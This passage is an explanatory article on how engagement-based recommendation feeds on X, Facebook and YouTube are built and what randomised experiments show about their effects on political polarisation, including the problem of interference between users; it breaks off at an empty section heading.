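# How Recommendation Systems Produce Polarisation: Mechanisms and the Evidence for Them

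## Feeds, polarisation and average effects

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use such systems, which rely heavily on predictions of how each user will react to each post. Researchers disagree about whether these feeds make societies more politically polarised. The question is hard to settle partly because most experiments measure what happens to individual users, while polarisation concerns how the members of a population relate to one another.

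### How a platform builds a feed

The simplest feed is chronological and involves no prediction. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default on most platforms before personalisation. Twitter stayed close to this model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Users could still see strangers' posts if accounts they followed reshared them. Ranking matters because it changes which posts a user reaches before closing the app, and Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

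X publishes the code for its "For You" feed, so that feed is the easiest to describe in detail. The documentation for its May release describes the sequence (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the system loads the list of accounts they follow and their recent engagement, meaning recorded reactions to posts such as clicks, likes, replies, reshares and viewing time. It then gathers candidate posts, some of which are recent posts by followed accounts. To find others from across the platform, a neural network represents the user and every post as lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

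A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, then takes each surviving candidate and estimates how probable it is that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, and so on through fifteen actions. Four of the fifteen are unwelcome: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

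score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action), summed over all the actions

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much engagement the system predicts from the user. The probabilities differ between users, and the model learns them from past behaviour. The weights are constants in a configuration file. They show only roughly which reactions the company wants more of, because a rare action needs a large weight to make any difference to the total.

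X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists many of them. The table applies six of them to two posts, a friend's holiday photograph and a post about a new bus lane. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: contribution | Bus lane: probability | Bus lane: contribution |
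|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.0025 | −0.108 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.00005 | −0.012 |
| **Score** | | | **0.156** | | **0.190** |

The user is less than a third as likely to like the bus-lane post, but it ranks higher because they are five times as likely to reply to it and a reply has ten times the weight of a like.

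The formula multiplies the −234 by the chance that this one viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports it has already received. On average that chance is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, as Antipov explains, so a small weight would hardly ever affect the order. After the release, people misread the large negative weights as applying to past reactions and began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, likewise wrote of points per action.

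The system then adjusts the summed score in several ways. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August code with the help of AI, lists these adjustments, including a discount for repeated posts by the same author and a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow. If the bus-lane post came from such an account, its score would fall to about 0.143 and the photograph would rank above it. The process ends with 35 posts, selected from a few thousand candidates.

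The weights in X's ranking change over time. In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). In August 2026 it had five times the weight. By early December, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had fallen from −43.2 to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by Mick, a user who goes through each release. The predictions change too. In October X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported. An experiment on a platform's ranking therefore tests one version of it, and a later version may behave differently.

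Other platforms differ more in the reactions they count than in the basic method. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes ordering suggested posts by what a user is "most likely to be interested in or engage with". Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes ordering posts from friends, groups and followed pages by what the user "will find most valuable and relevant", which leaves more room for aims other than engagement. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes Facebook's main target as a weighted average of likes, other reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube's as expected watch time.

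### Why an advertising business rewards engagement

A company might prefer to rank posts by whether they leave people well informed or glad they opened the app, but it has no good way to trace such results back to a single post. Engagement gives the system feedback on every post within seconds. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, treats this as the main reason that platforms settled on engagement as a stand-in for those goals.

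Advertising revenue is the goal with the most money behind it. A platform that is free to use makes money by showing ads. If the price of an ad and the number of ads per screen stay the same, revenue grows with the number of screens people scroll through, and people who find things to react to tend to stay longer and come back sooner. In the cautionary notes to its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) lists its ability to maintain engagement and its reliance on advertising among the factors that could cause its results to differ from its forecasts.

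This incentive has limits, because engagement is an imperfect proxy for revenue and pursuing the wrong kind can damage a company's product. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, then switched to watch time because clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails. X's negative weights presumably serve a similar purpose, since users who keep seeing posts they want to block may well leave. The incentive is also not inherently political, since an hour of recipes can carry as many ads as an hour of quarrels. The business model pushes feeds towards division only if divisive posts draw more engagement than the posts they displace, which has to be tested empirically.

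### Three meanings of polarisation

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions on political issues. Segregation is the degree to which people connect mainly with others on their own political side. Public debate conflates the three, but each can rise while the others stay the same.

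A hypothetical town has 200 residents, half of them supporters of a Left party and half of a Right party, all on one platform. On average, they rate their own side at 70 out of 100 and the other side at 50. On a scale from 0 (cut local taxes sharply) to 10 (raise them sharply), Left supporters average 6 and Right supporters average 4. Everyone follows ten accounts, five from each side. The table shows the town at the start and in three alternative futures.

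| | Affective gap | Distance on taxes | Follows within own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 points | 2 | 50% |
| A bitter campaign: each side now rates the other at 30 | 40 points | 2 | 50% |
| A budget crisis: the Left moves to 7, the Right to 3 | 20 points | 4 | 50% |
| A change of habits: everyone swaps three accounts from the other side for three from their own | 20 points | 2 | 80% |

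In real societies the three probably reinforce one another, but evidence about one is not by itself evidence about another. For example, a feed change that makes people's sources more one-sided may not change their feelings.

Ideological polarisation between parties can grow without anyone changing their views, through a process political scientists call sorting. Suppose half a town rates its preferred tax level at 3 and the other half at 7. One party draws 60% of its members from the high-tax camp and 40% from the low-tax camp, and the other party has the reverse mix. The party averages are then 5.4 and 4.6, a distance of 0.8. If people switch parties until each mix is 90–10, the averages move to 6.6 and 3.4, a distance of 3.2, yet a survey tracking each person's view on taxes would show no change.

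Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that affective polarisation, too, can be measured meaningfully only as a contrast between people's feelings towards their own side and towards the other.

### Thermometers and standard deviations

Researchers usually measure those feelings with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has used since the 1960s. Respondents rate a party, or the people who support it, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Each respondent's score is their rating of their own side minus their rating of the other side. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 scores 55, and the mean of these scores measures affective polarisation in the population. The score can rise because people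 dislike their opponents more or because they like their allies more, so some studies report the rating of the other side separately.

Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the outcome so that they can compare effects measured on different scales, such as thermometer points and steps on a tax scale. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If the standard deviation of the affective gap is 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points.

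Whether an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small depends on the comparison. A common rule of thumb in psychology counts even 0.2 as small, but the standard deviation compares an effect with the differences between people at one moment. Those differences are large, because some partisans loathe the other side and others hardly think about it. National averages change slowly. If a country's average gap were growing by 5 points a decade, an effect of 2.5 points would equal five years of that growth.

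Large samples make slight effects detectable. In a simple comparison of two groups of 10,000 people each, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extends about 0.03 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, or 0.7 of a point in this example. An estimate near zero from a study of that size therefore excludes all but very small average effects of that treatment on the participants over that period.

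### The average treatment effect

An effect is a difference between two states of affairs, of which only one ever occurs. Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the affective gap that a user would report after three months with engagement-based ranking, and Y(0) the gap that the same user would report after the same three months with a chronological feed. The effect of ranking on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all the users in question:

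average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. Suppose there are four users. With ranking their gaps would be 50, 42, 30 and 38 points, and without it 46, 42, 32 and 36. The individual effects are +4, 0, −2 and +2, and the average treatment effect is +1. One modest number covers a user whom ranking made noticeably more hostile and another whom it made less so.

No researcher can fill in both rows for real people, since a user cannot spend the same three months with both feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing people who chose a chronological feed with people who kept the ranked one does not solve it. People who switch may follow politics more closely or already be fed up with what they see, and the comparison would mix these differences with the effect of the feed.

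Random assignment deals with this. When a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups have the same expected mix of ages, interests and prior hostilities, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The average in the ranked group then estimates what the average would be if every participant had ranking, and the chronological group does the same for the alternative. In symbols:

E[Y | ranked] − E[Y | chronological] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

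Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but it does not keep them comparable if more people drop out of one group than the other, a common problem in long studies. Writing a user's outcome as Y(1) or Y(0) also assumes that the outcome depends on that user's own feed and not on their friends' feeds, which randomisation cannot guarantee. When one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, statisticians call this interference.

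Researchers have now run many experiments that change people's feeds, including a group of studies with Meta around the 2020 US election, and many of them found little or no effect on polarisation. One reasonable conclusion is that feeds are probably a minor cause, and that researchers should look instead at parties, television or the economy. But many researchers who know these results well still suspect that feeds have a large effect on society as a whole. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, for instance, argue that experiments on individuals probably understate what platforms do, because users affect one another. Researchers on both sides can accept every published average and still disagree about what would happen to a country's politics if all its feeds changed at once.

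## What experiments on individual users have found

The current debate dates from July 2023, when a team of academics and Meta employees published the first results of experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. Three papers appeared in *Science* and one in *Nature* (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Until then, most researchers had relied on surveys, browsing records or short sessions with simulated content, because they could not change what people saw in their own feeds.

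Working with Meta raised a question about the researchers' independence. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their plan before the data were available. Meta could not block publication.

### The 2020 Meta studies

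The best-known of these experiments replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and a separate sample of Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen part of each sample had a chronological feed. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. After three months, their affective polarisation and their views on political issues did not differ significantly from those of people who had kept the ranked feed.

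Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. Reshares could plausibly increase polarisation because they spread political news well beyond the followers of whoever first posted it. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary from George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, reports that people without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events. The researchers detected no change in their beliefs or opinions.

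Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea, that people grow more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. A Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group received the average score of its audience. For the treated half of the 23,377 participants, the system demoted everything from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own side, including non-political posts such as holiday photographs, because these can also signal which side their author belongs to. The demotion was as strong as the researchers could make it without leaving some feeds almost empty.

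Posts from like-minded sources made up 53.7% of posts in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. On a typical day, a treated participant saw 92 such posts, compared with 143 for a control participant. Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the missing posts than those from sources on the other side did. Treated participants were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

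Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Seven of the eight differences were 0.03 standard deviations or smaller, and the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 or more on any measure. The test for affective polarisation was more sensitive and could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations, or about half a point on the thermometer if the standard deviation is 25 points, as in the earlier example. The researchers also estimated 272 effects on subgroups, such as heavy consumers of political content, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

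For ethical reasons, the experiment only reduced like-minded content and never increased it. Nyhan and colleagues warn that increasing it could polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

Deactivation is the bluntest treatment because it removes the feed, the friends and the news all at once. The 2020 project included a deactivation experiment in the weeks before the election, and its estimated effects on affective polarisation were also close to zero. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier deactivation experiments, which had mixed results. In the United States, leaving Facebook had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, although people's positions on issues moved closer together. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook came to view other ethnic groups less favourably, possibly because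 Facebook was one of the few places where some of them met members of those groups.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. The results support two other findings from this line of work, that people who leave Facebook know less about the news and feel slightly better. When the results are pooled with earlier studies, the gain in well-being is 0.05 standard deviations. Quitting Facebook has a small average effect even on how people feel about their own lives, which helps in judging the size of its effects on polarisation.

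### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While the experiments were running, around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to how Facebook ranked its feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes affected the control group in the chronological-feed study and that the study's paper had not mentioned them. The study had therefore compared a chronological feed with a temporarily altered version of the ranked feed.

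Bagchi and colleagues estimated how much the emergency changes mattered using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that gap may have come from the emergency changes.

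The size of that part can be estimated roughly. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1, a gap of about 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, its share without them would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, a gap of 22%. But the drop began on 3 November and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which puts the gap without the changes at about 32%. Neither figure is precise, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the drop. On either figure, ranking still reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, though by less than the paper reported.

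The effect on polarisation is harder to estimate. If the emergency measures also made inflammatory posts less common in the ranked feed, the study may have understated how much ordinary ranking polarises people. Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to news and had no data on feelings, so their analysis can't show whether this happened.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but consider it inadequate, since the comparison feed changed partway through the experiment. The editors of *Science* published the criticism with an editorial saying that Meta's emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted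 the caveat to be more prominent than it would be in an ordinary letter. The dispute has since widened to the whole collaboration. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer both worked on the Meta studies, and *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

The results would have become outdated even without the emergency changes. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that nobody can replicate the experiments because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since 2020. Instagram, for instance, moved to a much more algorithmic feed after the study ended.

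### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics of YouTube usually worry about sequences of videos, in which each recommendation leads to another from the same side (a "filter bubble") or to something more extreme (a "rabbit hole"). For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on it.

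The first three experiments tested filter bubbles. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and about a week later they watched an assigned opening video. They then chose the next video from four recommendations, which the researchers had drawn from YouTube's own and filtered by topic and political side. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and then answered the questions again.

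The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the researchers found a significant effect in only two comparisons, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video moved 0.05. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

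The survey could evidently detect persuasion when it occurred. If it could not, a null result would mean little. The researchers randomly assigned moderates their opening videos, and among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who began with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment tested whether rabbit holes change people's opinions. Its 1,032 participants watched an assigned, fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. The increasingly extreme sequence was also artificial, since the researchers' analysis of video transcripts found that YouTube tended to recommend slightly more moderate videos after an extreme one.

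The main weakness is that the treatment was small and brief. In the first three experiments, it amounted to one more like-minded option out of four, for less than half an hour. Liu and colleagues reply that this is long for their field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, often with clear effects. But the critics' claim is about months or years of viewing, and Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also did not reproduce the way YouTube tailors recommendations to a person's viewing history.

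### Moving hostile posts up and down the feed

Researchers have since found a way to change real feeds without a platform's cooperation. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts the feed before it appears and sends it to the researchers' server, which reorders the posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

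A language model checked every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software classed posts with at least four of these features as hostile. The 1,256 participants who completed the study were split between two experiments, each with its own control group. One pushed hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. The other inserted extra hostile posts in line with the participant's own politics and raised exposure by 23%. The treatment lasted a week, after a three-day baseline.

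Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could therefore be negligible or almost twice the estimate. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because the effects in two separate groups were in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

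These figures cover only feelings towards the other party, not the gap between the two sides. Piccardi and colleagues took the final measurement the day after the treatment ended, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasts. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

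A much longer experiment followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, took three of the entries and added two of their own:

- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
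- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- **Add News** inserted news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

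Among the 9,386 participants, the five algorithms together reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, as they warmed to the other side and cooled a little towards their own. The two figures are not directly convertible because the index also includes questions about how comfortable people are with having friends in each party. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points to two and a half years of growth in affective polarisation in the United States, which has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades.

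Two of the five algorithms had statistically significant effects when tested separately: "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042). The other three estimates were in the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared every algorithm with the same control group of 2,729 people. If that group became more hostile by chance, all five algorithms would look beneficial.

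Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the treatment and control groups, so the comparison may well be fair. It is less clear that the people who stayed resemble ordinary users. The researchers recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, and they could not alter anyone's feed on a phone.

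The researchers found no change in support for partisan violence or in empathy with the other side, but general trust in other people rose slightly. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X, which suggests that a company can make its feed less divisive without losing much of its users' time.

### Different treatments test different claims

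At first glance, the Meta studies found no effect and the later experiments found one. The likely reason is that the experiments changed different things. Sample size does not explain the difference, because Nyhan and colleagues had many more participants than Piccardi and colleagues and could have detected a much smaller effect.

Switching users to a chronological feed tests whether ranking as a whole makes people more hostile. The switch changes many parts of the feed at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In 2020 the chronological feed showed people more politics, which might raise hostility, and less incivility, which might lower it. The overall effect was near zero. A policymaker would need to know this before requiring platforms to offer chronological feeds, but it does not show that each part of the feed is harmless. A later experiment by Gauthier and colleagues using X's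 own feed settings also found no change in affective polarisation, although some political opinions shifted.

Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts in people's feeds to test whether this kind of content affects their feelings, and the results suggest that it does. The finding would hold whether the posts had reached the feed through ranking, through reshares or because the user followed angry people. To conclude that engagement-based ranking polarises people, one also has to show that it puts more hostile posts in their feeds than they would otherwise see. The experiment provides only weak, mixed evidence of this. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

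The experiments also differed in how much hostile content they removed. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, a reduction of about a tenth. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts, although they defined hostility differently. They also chose people who saw many such posts, admitting only users whose feeds were at least 5% political. About a third of the posts participants saw concerned politics or social issues, compared with 6.9% for the median American Facebook user in 2020. It is therefore quite possible that changing the mix of sources on Facebook has almost no effect on people's feelings, while removing hostile posts from a political feed on X has a small one.

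### The case that the effects really are small

All the estimates are small. The 1.5-point effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came from algorithms that researchers had mostly designed to reduce polarisation. By comparison, a recent review of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, cited by Stray and colleagues, found an average effect of 5.4 points. Most of those attempts were one-off sessions, and their effects may not last.

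Budak and colleagues suggest that average effects should be small because most people see very little false or extremist content. Far-left and far-right sources together made up less than 0.5% of YouTube viewing time from 2016 to 2019, and fake news sites accounted for about 0.1% of Americans' media consumption once television is included. Exposure is also concentrated in a small minority. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites.

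Budak and colleagues argue that this minority mostly seeks the material out. Viewers of extremist YouTube channels were often subscribers or had followed links from other sites, and only 0.4% of the platform's recommendations led to such channels. In another study, bots trained on real people's viewing histories followed YouTube's recommendations and ended up watching less partisan content than the people had. After the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not fall, because they moved to similar sites. If demand drives exposure this much, changing a feed for a few months should have little effect on the average person's politics.

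The deactivation results fit this account. People who leave Facebook entirely feel much the same about the other party, so reordering their posts probably doesn't have a large direct effect on those feelings. This argument is not conclusive, since deactivation removes friendly and informative posts along with hostile ones, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a large direct effect.

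It is less certain how far the case extends to polarisation. Budak and colleagues wrote about misinformation and extremism, and explicitly left divisive content out of their review. Ordinary partisan hostility is much more common than either. Before the treatment began, posts that Piccardi and colleagues classed as hostile made up 10.6% of participants' feeds. The case also relies partly on the chronological-feed study, and Bagchi and colleagues cite the case as an example of drawing too much from that study's result.

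Concentrated exposure also makes averages less informative. Suppose a feed makes 1% of users 20 points more hostile and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average effect is 0.2 points, which even Nyhan and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed. Researchers could find the effect with a subgroup analysis only if they knew which users to look at and had recruited enough of them. Budak and colleagues want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers of false and extremist content, where they think the risk of harm is greatest.

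They also say that their evidence does not rule out algorithmic effects, and that most of it comes from the United States and Western Europe. Ceren Budak co-wrote both this review and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper, and Andrew Guess co-wrote the papers on the Challenge, the YouTube experiments and the main Meta studies, so the researchers do not form two camps. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people influence one another and those who post would adapt.

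The table lists the main experiments that changed people's feeds or recommendations.

| Source | Participants and length of treatment | Change | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook, plus an Instagram sample; 3 months | Chronological feed | No significant change |
| IDDP (summary) | Facebook users; 3 months | No reshares | No detectable change in beliefs or opinions |
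| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook; 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | None detected; 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 recruited for four experiments; one session each | Slanted or increasingly extreme videos | No consistent change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X; 7 days | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
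| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X; 7 days | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X; up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings, pooled | Index down 0.027 standard deviations; thermometer gap down 1.5 points |

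## Why individual effects may not add up to a collective effect

The experiments on real feeds changed what some hundreds or thousands of people saw while nearly everyone else on the platform carried on as before. A new law or a redesign would change everyone's feed at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the experiments are a poor guide to what would happen then. Their argument runs as follows:

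1. People who worry about social media mostly worry about a collective outcome, such as how polarised a country has become after years in which almost everyone used it.
2. The experiments estimate something else, the average effect of changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months.
3. That average equals the effect on society only if people respond independently of one another and a short treatment can stand in for a long one.
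4. On social media neither condition holds. Users influence one another, effects can feed on themselves over time, and beliefs formed over years may outlast whatever caused them (hysteresis).
5. These departures usually make an experiment's estimate smaller than the effect on society.

If all this is right, a result near zero gives little reassurance about society as a whole.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a power grid. Suppose engineers test whether surges in demand cause blackouts by imposing a surge on a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, nothing fails, and the engineers conclude that surges are harmless. If they impose the surge on enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. The two groups again look alike, so comparing them shows no effect, even though the surge caused the blackout.

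Few researchers would dispute that the experiments leave a lot out. Munger, for instance, points out that even the Meta studies could not manipulate the platform's history or its effects on the people who make content. Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter and whether they usually hide an effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that experiments on individuals suit some purposes. A deactivation experiment measures the effect of leaving social media while everyone else stays online, which is the situation facing someone who is thinking of taking a break.

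The national figure for affective polarisation is an average of individual scores, so the adding up itself is not the problem. Individual effects can still fail to add up to the collective one because each person's score may depend on other people's feeds, or because the effects take longer to develop than the experiment lasts.

### Direct, indirect and platform-wide effects

If there is no interference between users, a user with a given feed ends up equally hostile whether their friends have ranked or chronological feeds. Statisticians often include the absence of interference in the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.

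Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, drop the assumption and let each person's outcome depend on the full list of who has the treatment. The effect of a feature then has two parts. The direct effect is the change in a person's outcome when that person alone gets the feature. The indirect effect is the further change when everyone else gets it too. Together they make up the platform-wide effect, the difference between everyone having the feature and no one having it. Averaged over all users:

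direct effect = Y(only this person has it) − Y(no one has it)

indirect effect = Y(everyone has it) − Y(only this person has it)

platform-wide effect = Y(everyone has it) − Y(no one has it)

*Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) points out that this definition of the platform-wide effect requires no theory of how users influence one another. Measuring the effect is much harder than defining it. The fundamental problem of causal inference applies here to the whole platform, because there is only one Facebook and researchers can observe it under only one assignment of feeds at a time.

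The control group does not solve this, because the treatment can affect it too. In the model that Eckles and colleagues use, people respond to what their friends did in the previous period. The treatment affects only its recipients in the first period, then reaches their friends in the second and friends of friends in the third. Most users of a large platform belong to one connected network, so the effects can eventually reach almost anyone.

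### A chronological feed among ranked ones

Interference is easy to trace in the experiment that gave people a chronological feed. Suppose Ana has the ordinary ranked feed and Ben, who is in the treatment group, has a chronological one. The algorithm shows Ana a stranger's furious post about a bus lane because it predicts that she will reply, and she reshares it. Ben follows Ana, so the post appears in his chronological feed even though an algorithm chose it for Ana. If everyone had a chronological feed, probably neither of them would have seen the post.

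The researchers who ran the experiment offered this as one explanation for finding no change in polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly note that, in the experiment that demoted like-minded sources, the posts available to fill participants' feeds came largely from people whose own feeds had not changed. They conclude that interference probably biased even the estimated effect on individuals towards zero. Interference cannot have cancelled the treatment, though, because participants saw about a third fewer like-minded posts.

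The browser-extension experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. Their software moved hostile posts down the feed however they got there, so it would have moved Ana's reshare down too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that this may be why the experiment found a stronger effect than the Meta studies did. This is plausible, but the experiment also removed far more hostile content, which could explain the difference without any interference.

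Changing only a few feeds can also mislead because, as squidgetx (2023) argues in *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, years of ranking have shaped what people and companies post. When an algorithm picks out the best posts, publishers can put out many mediocre ones without penalty. If a platform then switches ranking off for a few users, they see those mediocre posts unfiltered. With no ranking anywhere, publishers would have more reason to hold back. The experiment may therefore make a chronological feed look worse than it would be if everyone had one. This could account for some of the extra untrustworthy content that participants saw, and for some of the 21% drop in the time they spent on Facebook. It is unclear whether it raised or lowered their hostility.

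### How a small effect could grow or shrink

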